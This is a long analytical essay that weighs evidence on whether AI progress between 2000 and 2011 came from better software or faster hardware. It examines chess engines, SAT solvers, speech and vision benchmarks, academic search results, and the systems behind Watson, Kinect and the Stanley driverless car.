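Better software added 355 rating points to the leading chess programs between 2001 and 2008. On the same hardware, the 2008 program should score about 89 percent against the 2001 program. Doubling hardware speed adds 70 points, so the software improvement was equivalent to about five doublings. Progress was uneven, though. The leaders gained only 17 points between 2003 and 2005, less than the margin of error, and an observer at the end of 2005 could reasonably have thought that chess software had stalled.

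The same list shows what better machines contributed. Moving from an older 450-megahertz machine to the Athlon raised Chess Tiger 14's rating by 76 points. Moving from the Athlon to the four-core, 2.4-gigahertz computer that the association adopted in 2008 raised Deep Rybka 3's rating by 123. The total gain from Chess Tiger on the oldest machine to Rybka on the newest was therefore 554 points, of which 199 came from hardware and 355, or 64 percent, from software.

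The order of the upgrades matters less here than it did for SAT. Shredder 8 rates 2800 on the Athlon and 2889 on the four-core machine, while Deep Rybka 3 rates 3071 and 3194. Rybka leads by 271 points on the old machine and 305 on the new one. Part of the extra 34 points probably comes from Rybka using all four cores, which Shredder 8 could not do.

Ratings on the list level off again after 2008. On the four-core machine, Deep Rybka 4, the leader in 2011, is only 5 points above Deep Rybka 3. But the list omits Houdini, which Grace names as the top-rated program in 2013, so it may not capture some of the progress.

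Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, slowed down a modern chess program to estimate how well it would have played on older computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he estimated that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. After measuring program speeds more directly, he moved the date to 1997 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). IBM needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat Kasparov that year, and PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better algorithms were worth roughly ten years of hardware. The three-year revision gives an idea of the uncertainty.

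His measurements also show that the Elo gain from doubling the number of positions examined varies a great deal. Halving that number four times lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 97 points when it started at 17 million positions per move, but by 899 points when it started at 68,000. The rule of 70 points per doubling is a rough average for the middle of the range, so converting Elo into hardware is less reliable than it seems.

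In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke gave an old program more time to see how much it needed to match a new one. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast at running the program. The software improvement was therefore equivalent to five doublings of compute, compared with three from hardware. Measured in Elo, the faster hardware closed between 30 and 50 percent of the gap, depending on which rating list is used for the total. All the games were very short, at 30 seconds or less.

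*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) reports that Robert Hyatt, a veteran chess programmer, got the opposite result with his own program, Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Computers had become about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings, and Hyatt's experiments suggested that each doubling added about 80 points. Hardware would then account for about 800 points, or two thirds of the total gain.

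Hyatt thought both numbers were too high but expected their ratio to hold. That ratio depends on multiplying a measured gain by ten, and Hippke's figures give reason to doubt that the gain stays constant. Crafty was also no longer among the best programs, and even the later Crafty 25 rates 167 points below Deep Rybka 3 on the association's four-core machine. If Crafty had been level with the leaders in 1995 (which it may not have been), the software gain for the field would be at least 527 points, still only 40 percent of the total. Hyatt's period also includes the late 1990s, when processors were improving by about half every year, whereas the Swedish comparison mostly covers the slower years that followed.

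### Are these fields typical?

Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, and this applies to most of the evidence here. Kurzweil, for example, used Grötschel's 43,000-fold gain to show how quickly software improves, but Carl Shulman objected that the advisers had discussed many areas and Kurzweil had picked the one with the largest speedup. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reviews several of the studies above, notes that some fields stagnate while others improve quickly.

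Sorting is a counterexample, and it shows that an algorithm can stop improving because it is already nearly as good as possible. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least about log₂(n!) comparisons on average, and merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, already comes close to that limit. Programmers have since found ways to use memory and processors better, but no better sequence of comparisons could have brought a thousandfold gain. Nobody has shown that speech recognition or vision was near such a limit in 2000.

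Measured progress in SAT solving can depend greatly on which problems are selected. The researcher João Marques-Silva collected problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain of about 16,000-fold, though it is unclear how much of this came from better machines. In the competitions that Grace studied, the average problem took 35 percent less time after two years.

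Grace sensibly concluded that competitions are better evidence than examples chosen afterwards, and that problems singled out early are better evidence than problems that attracted attention because they were improving. She also warned that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about, especially if developers use the measure to guide their work. For instance, a recogniser's accuracy on a fixed set of recordings can grow faster than the range of situations in which the recogniser is useful.

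By those standards, Grötschel's example is nearly worthless as a guide to algorithms in general, and Bixby's results should count for less. The SAT competitions and the chess ratings are much better evidence. Both were under way before anyone knew how the programs would perform, and computer chess had been a standard test of AI for decades. Both also show software gains in the 2000s at least as large as the gains from hardware. These results refute the claim that progress on these tasks came only from hardware. They also refute the claim that software stalled, if we look at the decade as a whole and not at its flat stretches. They can't establish that algorithms usually keep pace with chips.

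Grace's overall estimate of 50 to 100 percent of the hardware gain is more cautious than most of the results above. In doublings, the algorithmic gain that Koch and colleagues measured was 73 percent of the hardware gain for linear problems and 131 percent for mixed-integer ones. In Elo, the figure is 45 percent for Crafty and 178 percent for the Swedish list. (Hanson later suggested that the two rates are similar because better hardware helps researchers find better algorithms.)

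The evidence from the six fields behind the estimate is also very uneven. For chess, Grace found a steady gain of about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half due to hardware, and Go was similar. The split was also about even in physics simulations, but the source was a report arguing for more funding for them. The record for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set a record rose about 10,000-fold, so the contribution of better methods is unclear. The sixth field was machine learning, which included speech recognition, translation and computer vision. Grace had accuracy figures for it but no measurements that separated software from hardware, so the estimate of 50 to 100 percent does not really cover the tasks that people were arguing about in 2010.

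## Did speech recognition, vision and translation stop improving?

Most complaints about a stall concerned speech recognition, computer vision and language. Grace had only accuracy figures for these fields. Those are enough to check the claim if they come from the same test, but often they don't, because the organisers of the yearly contests kept changing the recordings, pictures and texts.

### Speech recognition

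In *Rest in Peas*, the essay Econlib's readers were arguing about, Fortner (2010) wrote that computers' accuracy in recognizing ordinary conversation "topped out at 80%" in 2001, while people can reach 98 percent. He said that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change when they checked in 2006. He attributed the gains before 2001 mainly to faster computers and larger collections of digital text, since the core method dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Fortner was therefore making the hardware-only claim about the years before 2001 and the stall claim about the years after.

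His explanation was that a recogniser chooses among similar-sounding phrases partly by how common each one is, so it tends to pick "serve as the inspiration" over "serve as the installation", which is ten times rarer. But the meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unusual words, which such a program tends to replace with common ones.

Fortner's evidence was a chart of results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran regular tests of speech recognisers. In the comments on EconLog (2010), Econlib's blog, Mark Bahner replied that Fortner had reproduced only one curve from the chart, and that this curve ended in 2002. It had levelled off only a year earlier, so it is weak evidence of a plateau. Another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and showed accuracy still improving. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone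 conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, which supports Bahner on the dates. Fortner believed that NIST had stopped these tests after 2002.

The best-known record of progress in speech recognition comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives word error rates of 43 percent in 1995, 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004, and estimates about 4 percent for human listeners. On these figures, progress appears to have slowed markedly but not stopped, with errors falling by about 15 percent a year until 2000 and about 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2004.

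The figures are hard to compare because they come from different recordings. The 19.3 percent covers only half of the March 2000 test, and the other half came from CallHome, a harder collection. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2001) gives the Cambridge University system's error rate on the whole test as 25.4 percent, so its rate on CallHome must have been about 31 percent. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) reports that the error rate of Cambridge's 2001 system ranged from 18.3 to 32.1 percent across the parts of a single test set. The choice of recordings could therefore change the result by about 14 points, more than three times the apparent gain between 2000 and 2004.

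The choice of system mattered even more. A public-domain recogniser that Sundaram, Ganapathiraju and colleagues entered in the 2000 test had an error rate of 43.4 percent on the Switchboard half, no better than IBM's figure for 1995.

NIST also used new recordings in 2002 and 2004. Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002) report an overall error rate of 23.9 percent for Cambridge's 2002 system, only slightly below the 25.4 percent of 2000. Those two rates alone don't show whether the system had barely improved or the calls had become harder.

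Running new systems on old recordings is a better test, and several teams did it. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) found that Cambridge's 2000 system made 11 percent fewer errors on the 1998 test than its 1998 system had. Later gains were larger. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a speech programme called EARS from 2002 to 2004, and its teams set aside some recordings to measure progress. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), of the company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, reported an error rate of 13.5 percent on these recordings in 2004. That was 22.8 percent below the rate of their 2003 system, which must have been about 17.5 percent. IBM's 2004 system made about 21 percent fewer errors on the 2003 test than the best system of 2003. The 2004 gains came two years after Fortner's plateau began.

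Speech recognition still improved more slowly than DARPA wanted. *STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) lists a target of cutting telephone-speech errors fivefold over five years, or about 27 percent a year.

Faster chips explain little of the 2004 gain, at least in the recognition step. The 2003 system from BBN and LIMSI had no time limit. For 2004, *The EARS Fall 2004 Rich Transcription Evaluation Plan* (2004) set accuracy targets for systems that spent at most twenty hours on each hour of telephone speech, and BBN and LIMSI's 2004 system took 18.3 on a 3.4-gigahertz processor. But IBM's gain came partly from training on about ten times as much recorded speech, and processing all of it took computing power.

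New training methods also helped. Recognisers compared short slices of sound with statistical models of speech sounds. Older training adjusted the models to make the correct words as probable as possible. Discriminative training, which Cambridge had adopted by 2000, instead widens the gap between the correct words and the wrong ones that the recogniser might confuse with them. In Cambridge's 2001 system, a component with the older training had an error rate of 30.5 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for a similar one with discriminative training. Researchers were still finding better ways to fit the framework to the data, even if it was as old as Fortner claimed.

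There is much less evidence for 2005 to 2010. NIST's series moved to meetings, which are often harder to transcribe than telephone calls, so the scores can't extend the telephone record. In 2002, a single distant microphone had produced nearly twice the error rate of microphones worn by the speakers. Saon and colleagues say development of the older statistical models peaked in 2004, and the next big gain they mention came with neural networks in 2011. Together with the check at Carnegie Mellon, for which Fortner gives no figures, this suggests that progress on telephone speech slowed, but about three years later than he thought.

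Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, objected to the 80 percent figure. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he wrote that accuracy means nothing outside a well-defined context, and that recognisers tuned for one service averaged 90 percent or higher. Bahner cited the software company Nuance's claim that version 9 of its dictation program could reach 99 percent right after installation. Version 8, from 2004, could do so only after the user read a script aloud.

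Both companies had products to sell, so these numbers deserve some suspicion. But dictation from one careful speaker is easier to transcribe than a chat between two strangers, so dictation software can become a useful product even while scores on transcribing conversation stand still.

### Object and face recognition

The PASCAL contests, which a European research network ran every year until 2012, were a standard test of computer vision. For each of twenty kinds of object, such as chairs or buses, a program had to determine whether a photograph contained one (classification) and mark its location with a box (detection). A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the program's box and the true box was more than half of the total area they covered.

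The organisers scored programs by average precision. In classification, the program ranks all the test pictures by its confidence that each contains a chair. The scorer goes down the list and notes, at each point, what share of the pictures so far contain one. The score is the average of these shares over the whole range, from the first chair found to the last. It is 100 percent if every picture with a chair ranks above every picture without one.

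Until 2008, the contest used new pictures each year. From 2009 the organisers added new pictures to the old ones, which let Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, score all the entries from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test pictures. The best classification score for each of the twenty objects was higher in 2012 than in 2009, though some dipped in between. Detection also improved for most objects, but less strongly. Grace describes progress in detection as slow in 2011, when some scores fell.

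| Year | Training pictures | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,054 | Winner describes each image patch by several templates instead of one | Joint winner models an object as a set of movable parts |
| 2010 | 10,103 | Winner combines patch counts with the output of an object detector | Winner adds texture and context to the parts model |
| 2011 | 11,540 | University of Amsterdam entry looks for objects in regions that the program has outlined first | Slow progress, with some declines |
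| 2012 | 11,540 | Winner treats different types of chair, for example, as sub-categories | Winner tests outlined regions with costlier features |

The number of training pictures grew by 64 percent between 2009 and 2011, so some of the early gains may be due to more data. The organisers added no classification pictures in 2012, yet that year's winner beat the best entries of 2011 on nineteen of the twenty objects. Unless the winning team also used far more computing power, better methods must account for most of that improvement. In segmentation, where a program labels every pixel, the 2012 winner scored 4 points higher than the 2011 winner, but the organisers had supplied more training data for that task.

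Scores in 2012 still left plenty of room for improvement. The winning classification entry averaged 82 percent, ranging from 97 for aeroplanes to 58 for potted plants, and the winning detection entry averaged 41 percent. The comparison starts in 2009, so it doesn't cover most of the decade, and a critic writing in 2010 had at most one year of change to judge by.

Face recognition has a longer record, with US government tests between 1993 and 2006 that measured how well programs could decide whether two photographs showed the same person. A program can wrongly match two strangers or wrongly reject two pictures of one person, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. For a fair comparison, the results that Grace reproduces show how often each program rejected a true match when its false matches were fixed at one in a thousand. That rejection rate fell steeply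 over the period.

The tests used three different sets of photographs, so some of the fall may be due to better pictures. Recognising faces is also a narrower problem than recognising objects, since all faces have much the same layout while chairs come in many shapes. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a general stall in computer vision.

### Translation and parsing

NIST scored machine translation with BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many short word sequences a program's output shares with human translations. Grace reports that most teams that took part in both the 2008 and 2009 tests, translating Arabic or Chinese into English, scored better in 2009. This is evidence that translation had not completely stopped improving at the end of the decade, but two years of results are too few to establish a trend.

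Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60 to 77 percent in 1989, 90 percent in 1992, 92.0 percent in 2005, 90.6 percent in 2007 and 93.2 percent in 2008. The last three figures come from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warn that they aren't directly comparable. Russell and Norvig also mention criticism that researchers were fitting their parsers too closely to a few collections of text. If the figures were comparable, the error rate would have fallen by about a third between 1992 and 2008, or only 2.4 percent a year.

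That criticism may help explain a much lower estimate in Fortner's essay. Ted Briscoe, a Cambridge professor, told him that parsers were, "very crudely", about 80 percent right on unrestricted text. A parser that does well on the usual test collection can do much worse on other kinds of sentences.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that this kind of levelling off was normal. In his view, the best software for most vision and language tasks reaches a plateau well below human ability and then improves very slowly. In an email that Grace quotes, he illustrates the usual pattern with the task of deciding what a pronoun such as "she" refers to. A program that simply chooses the most recent candidate will be right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. A moderate amount of work on fairly simple statistics and rules brings a clear improvement, and a great deal of data and tuning brings a little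 more. After that, researchers can only keep adding data and tuning, for smaller and smaller returns.

For translation, Davis gave the example of a researcher who had raised a BLEU score from the competition's 0.35 to 0.37. Davis was not impressed, but a colleague who specialised in language processing told him that two points were very hard to gain. Davis also mentioned FRUMP, a 1979 program that extracted facts from news stories. A single graduate student wrote it without statistical learning, and it got about 40 percent of the facts right. Some 35 years later, comparable programs scored in the mid-60s.

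This is a plausible description of parsing after 1992 and perhaps of speech after 2004. Davis acknowledged that it rests largely on impressions. He did not systematically track the numbers, and he said the FRUMP comparison was not like for like. He also said that startling improvements sometimes happened.

Progress may stall with one family of methods and resume when researchers find another. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore argued that error rates in conversational speech recognition were approaching a floor of between 20 and 50 percent. IBM's system had already gone below 20 percent on telephone calls in 2004, and neural networks soon reduced the rate further.

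### Were the reported gains real?

Even a rising score can mislead if the improvement disappears in practice or if researchers compare their new method with a weak older one. Both criticisms appeared in the 2000s, supported by data.

Classifiers are programs that assign cases to categories, such as loan applicants to good and bad risks. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006), a statistician, argued that simple classifiers achieve most of the possible gain and sophisticated ones add only small refinements. These refinements may disappear in practice because the population can change after training, the categories may be partly arbitrary, or the designer may have minimised the wrong kind of error. Published comparisons are also unreliable, because researchers know how to get the best results from their own favourite method.

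To measure the gains, Hand took ten data sets at random from a large collection of published results. For each he compared the best method in the literature with linear discriminant analysis, a technique from the 1930s that separates categories using a weighted sum of the measurements. His baseline was a rule that puts every case in the largest category. On one set of image segments, the baseline was wrong 76.0 percent of the time, the linear method 8.3 percent and the best method 1.4 percent. The linear method had therefore made (76.0 − 8.3) ÷ (76.0 − 1.4), or 91 percent, of the possible improvement. Five of the ten were:

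| Data set | Baseline error | Linear method | Best method | Linear method's share of the gain | Linear errors ÷ best errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Gene splicing | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

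The share was at least 85 percent on all ten. Hand also cited the computer scientist Robert Holte, who had found that rules using a single variable were only about 3 percentage points less accurate than a sophisticated program on most of the data sets he studied.

The statistician Jerome Friedman drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. In *Comment* (2006), he compared the ratio of errors and pointed out that the linear method made at least 45 percent more errors than the best method on over half of the data sets. If a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many mistakes, he wrote, the post office pays twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail. He accepted that choosing the best published result after the fact makes the newer methods look better than they are. He also agreed with most of Hand's other warnings, but he thought they showed that the early gains had been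 the easy ones, not that the later gains were illusory.

In reply, Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, said that both readings of the table were right, like seeing a glass as half empty or half full. He agreed that there had been substantial advances but restated his claim more mildly, saying that their practical impact had been inflated. How much the advances matter in practice depends largely on the application. Hand worked on credit scoring and fraud, where people's behaviour changes and a small advantage may not last. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, supported him from experience of credit scoring. Friedman, by contrast, had in mind science and engineering, where conditions are more stable.

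Hand's and Friedman's measures can differ widely in speech recognition. BBN and LIMSI reduced their word error rate from about 17.5 percent in 2003 to 13.5 percent a year later. Hand's measure starts from a recogniser that outputs nothing, which has an error rate of 100 percent, so the 2003 system had already made 95 percent of the improvement. By Friedman's measure, it made 30 percent more errors than its successor. If someone has to correct the transcript by hand, Friedman's measure is closer to the amount of work involved.

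Hand's argument also fits speech and vision less well than it fits credit scoring. He explained in his rejoinder that simple boundaries usually work because people choose measurements that help tell the categories apart. A lender records income, for example, because it helps predict repayment. A camera records every pixel whether or not it helps identify an object, and no weighted sum of raw pixels will reliably separate chairs from sofas.

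The second criticism concerned search engines. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of published results on the test collections of TREC, a series of search contests. Each collection has documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. The usual measure is the average precision used in the PASCAL contests, averaged over all the queries. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counted 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008 and noted the score before and after each paper's new technique was applied.

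Most of the 108 papers claimed an improvement, but the scores showed no upward trend. Only three papers reported a result better than the best automatic entry in the original contest. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, which beat all but four of the results published since Terrier's release. The papers also used 83 different variants of the collections, which made weak results hard to notice. Scores did improve on one task, finding good starting pages on a topic on the web.

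Researchers can steadily report improvements without advancing the field if they start from weak systems. Suppose the best known system scores 0.28. A new technique in one paper raises a system's score from 0.20 to 0.22, and a different technique in another paper raises a score from 0.21 to 0.23. Both gains may be statistically significant, but each technique advances the field only if it also improves the system at 0.28, which may already get the same benefit in another way.

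*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) partly rebutted this claim. TREC queries come in short and long versions. The best contest entries had usually used the long ones, which give a program more information, while many of the later papers used only the short ones. Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the chart to compare only results from short queries. More than one published result had beaten the best contest score on every collection in the chart, and most had on two of the collections, so the field had made some progress.

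Kharazmi and colleagues nevertheless confirmed the complaint about weak starting points. They applied newer techniques to 71 search runs of varying quality and found that a significant gain on a weak run did not predict a gain on a strong one, and that some techniques made the strong runs worse. They also cited evidence that disagreement among the human judges may limit how high a score can go. If so, flat scores would partly reflect that limit in the test.

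The problem continued after the 2000s. Lin (2018) complained that search researchers were still choosing convenient comparisons. According to *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), he cited two recent papers that reported gains over weak systems but did no better than a well-tuned conventional method. A news article republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, reports a similar result for image retrieval. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University tested a dozen versions of one component of the training method under the same conditions and found no improvement in accuracy since 2006.

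All of this concerns academic research. Flat scores on the TREC collections that Armstrong and colleagues studied don't show that commercial web search stopped improving. Companies such as Google could use records of what users clicked on to improve their results, and the TREC collections contain no such records.

### Field by field

| Field | What happened | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
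| Telephone speech, 1998–2004 | Kept improving, fastest in 2003–2004 | Good: new systems on old recordings |
| Telephone speech, 2005–2010 | Probably slowed | Weak: no NIST telephone tests |
| Object recognition, 2000–2008 | Cannot be judged | New pictures every year |
| Object recognition, 2009–2012 | Classification improved, detection less so | Good, but only four contests |
| Face recognition, 1993–2006 | Improved quickly | Fair: the photographs changed |
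| Translation | Improved from 2008 to 2009; the rest cannot be judged | One pair of years |
| Parsing, 1992–2008 | Slowed | Weak: the scores are not comparable |
| Academic document search, 1998–2008 | Slowed, with some gains on short queries | Good on the flat scores, disputed on their meaning |

Face recognition did not stall, and neither did telephone speech recognition up to 2004. Parsing and document search came closest to stalling, and perhaps telephone speech recognition did after 2004. The slow progress in these fields is also evidence against the idea that AI improved only because computers did. Processors kept getting faster throughout, and if that had been enough to improve old methods, parsers and search programs should have improved much more than they did.

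## Were the AI products of 2011 old algorithms on faster computers?

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two former champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. Aaronson asked whether anyone could have built something like it in 2000 and, if not, what had changed since. The same questions apply to four other AI products then getting attention: phone speech assistants, Microsoft's Kinect game controller, Google Translate, and the driverless cars that came out of DARPA's races.

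People who call an algorithm old may mean that its idea was published long ago, or that a version good enough to use has existed for a long time. The first usable version may have come decades after the idea.

### Watson

A *Jeopardy!* clue describes something, and the first contestant to press a button gets to name it. Wrong answers cost money, so a good player also has to know when not to answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the Watson program did both.

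Watson first parses the clue and looks for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is "castling". It then searches a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and books in several ways, which produces several hundred candidate answers. Quick tests cut these to about 100. For each one left, Watson searches again with the candidate added to the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rate the passages it finds. It then uses weights learned from old clues to combine the scores into a probability that each candidate is right. It presses the button only if the best probability is high enough.

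For one clue, Watson had to name the person who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and it found a passage about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compares grammatical structure rates Nixon higher because Nixon was the one pardoned.

Many of Watson's parts were old. One of its scorers finds matching stretches of text with an algorithm from 1981. Its parser goes back to 1990, and its scheme for combining scores draws on work from 1991 and 1992. But Watson needed a learning technique from 2008 to handle scores that appear for only a few clues.

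Watson was not mainly old algorithms on a fast computer. IBM's researchers first tried to build it from published methods, and spent many months adding them to a conventional question-answering program, with little effect on its accuracy. They then replaced almost everything, and settled on the final design late in 2007.

Four people developed PIQUANT, IBM's earlier program, over six years, and it ranked among roughly the top five in TREC's question-answering contests. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered 13 percent of 500 randomly chosen *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. Watson was above 50 percent by September 2008. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system got 71.1 percent of 3,508 unseen clues right. Watson's accuracy on the 70 percent of clues it was most confident about rose from about 70 percent at the end of 2008 to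 about 85 percent in 2010. Human winners buzz in first on 40 to 50 percent of clues and usually get 85 to 95 percent of those right.

This rise reflects better software, because a faster computer would have made PIQUANT give the same wrong answers sooner. PIQUANT also had enough time and text. TREC allowed a week for 500 questions, or about 20 minutes each, and the library that PIQUANT searched in the *Jeopardy!* trial contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues.

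Some of the rise came from tailoring Watson to the quiz, while PIQUANT had only those four weeks of tailoring. TREC's questions make a fairer comparison. PIQUANT and a program from Carnegie Mellon University both scored below 50 percent on them. Watson's software, after borrowing a few components from both, passed 60 percent in 2008 and reached 67 percent in 2010.

No single invention explains the improvement. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered Watson's accuracy from 71.1 to 50.0 percent, but removing any one of them lowered it by less than a point. The main novelty was a design that let researchers add a method, test it on thousands of clues and keep it only if the whole system improved. Gianchandani (2011) reports in *Watson's Lead Developer* that David Ferrucci, the project's leader, said several of Watson's components also beat the published results on standard measures.

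Watson's speed came from its hardware. At the end of 2008, it took up to two hours to answer a question on a single processor. Brown and colleagues put the later system's average at 20 to 30 minutes, with a few questions taking nearly two hours. Because Watson can score its candidate answers separately, IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and got an answer in about three seconds. For an average question, that is 400 to 600 times as fast as one processor.

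A desktop computer of 2000 ran a serial program at about a seventeenth of the speed of a 2010 one, so it would have needed roughly six to eight hours per question to run Watson. It would also have had too little memory. *A Hardware & Software Overview* (Dow, 2011) lists 16 terabytes for Watson's machine. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Watson could do 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 could do 4.9 trillion. At that ratio, the supercomputer would have taken about 50 seconds per question. This estimate is rough because most of Watson's work is processing text, not arithmetic.

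Watson's software would therefore have found most of the answers on the best computer of 2000, but far too late to buzz in. If Watson's computer had run question-answering software from 2000, it would have answered quickly but usually been wrong.

Computing power did help IBM find the better software. Its researchers ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each. The total of 11 million hours would keep about 420 processors, or several thousand from the year 2000, running day and night for those three years. The researchers doubted that they would have thought of many of the experiments without the machines to run them. Some of the text Watson used was also new, since Wikipedia only started in 2001. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides for a talk, lists online text, linked databases, statistical language methods and parallel computing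 as the reasons the time was right for such a system.

Aaronson argued in the comments that if Watson had been infeasible ten years earlier, this would be great news for AI, because it would support the view that language understanding had required more computing power and memory, not an understanding of how the brain is organised. But this follows only if hardware was the sole obstacle, and PIQUANT's 13 percent is strong evidence that it wasn't. IBM sells computers, so it had no obvious reason to understate their role.

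### Kinect

Kinect, which Microsoft released for its Xbox 360 console in November 2010, let people control games by moving their bodies. Its camera measures the distance to every point in view 30 times a second. The software then works out where the player's head, hands and knees are. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, by Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, describes the method.

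The program assigns each pixel to one of 31 body parts, such as the left elbow. It does this with three decision trees, each of which asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions about the pixel. If d(x) is the depth at pixel x, and u and v are two offsets, each question computes

d(x + u/d(x)) − d(x + v/d(x))

and checks whether the result is above a threshold. This compares the depths at two points near the pixel. Dividing the offsets by d(x) shrinks them when the player stands further away, so that they always span the same distance on the body. If one of the points lies well above the pixel, for example, the result is large at the top of the head, where that point falls on the distant background, and close to zero on the chest.

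After its last question, each tree gives a probability for every body part, and the program averages the results from the three trees. It then finds where the pixels for each part cluster in space and places the joint a few centimetres behind the surface.

Decision trees date from the 1980s, randomised ones from 1997 and forests of them from 2001. A 2005 paper on recognising points in images supplied the training procedure and inspired the depth questions. Microsoft's researchers added the idea of labelling body parts as a step towards finding the joints, and a new way to get training data. They recorded about 500,000 frames of people dancing, kicking and running, and kept 100,000 distinct poses. A graphics program then drew these poses on 15 body models, varying the clothes, hair and camera angle. The program could label each pixel correctly because it had drawn the pictures. *Efficient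 Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, a later paper by Shotton, Girshick and colleagues, calls this varied artificial training set the key to the method.

Faster chips can't explain Kinect's speed. Its program took less than 5 milliseconds per picture on the graphics chip of the Xbox 360, a console on sale since 2005. An earlier method that also labelled body parts took about 40 seconds per picture, or 8,000 times as long, though on a different machine. Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues also compared their program with a leading method from 2010, using pictures supplied by that method's developers. Kinect's program located joints considerably more accurately and ran at least ten times as fast, even though the pictures came from a different type of camera.

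Three trees with twenty questions each, at up to five arithmetic operations per question, require 300 operations per pixel. A 640-by-480 picture needs about 92 million operations, and 30 pictures a second need 2.8 billion. By this estimate, a desktop computer of 2000 with a 1-gigahertz processor would have been at least three times too slow. It might have kept up at half the resolution in each direction, which needs a quarter of the work, but the estimate leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory and finding the joints.

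Training would have been slow but possible in 2000. Microsoft trained three decision trees on a million pictures in about a day, using 1,000 processor cores. A thousand processors from 2000 would have needed two or three weeks. The camera was a more serious obstacle, because depth cameras reached a consumer price only with Kinect.

### The desert races

In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none completed more than 5 percent of it. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a second race and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen converted by Stanford University's team, won in just under seven hours.

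Processors were getting about 21 percent faster each year, so they became only about a third faster in the nineteen months between the races. The course was different in 2005, and the teams had had more time for testing, so the results don't reflect better algorithms alone. But making the computer a third faster can't get a car that fails within seven miles to the finish.

Stanley also had computing power to spare. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that the vehicle carried six computers. Three ran the race software, one recorded data, and two did nothing. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so the Stanford team decided to treat driving "as a software problem".

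Five lasers on Stanley's roof scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. The lasers pointed as far as 30 metres ahead, so if the software's estimate of the car's tilt was off by even half a degree, flat ground could appear to have a step in it. This test wrongly marked 12.6 percent of the drivable ground as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles would have forced Stanley off the road.

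Instruments that measured tilt accurately enough would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team solved the problem with statistics instead. They noticed that the false steps were largest when the two laser readings were far apart in time, because the error in the estimated tilt had more time to drift. The new test therefore allowed for more error as the time gap grew, and marked an obstacle only if a real step was probable enough. To set the test's parameters, a person drove the car over clear ground, which gave the software examples of drivable terrain.

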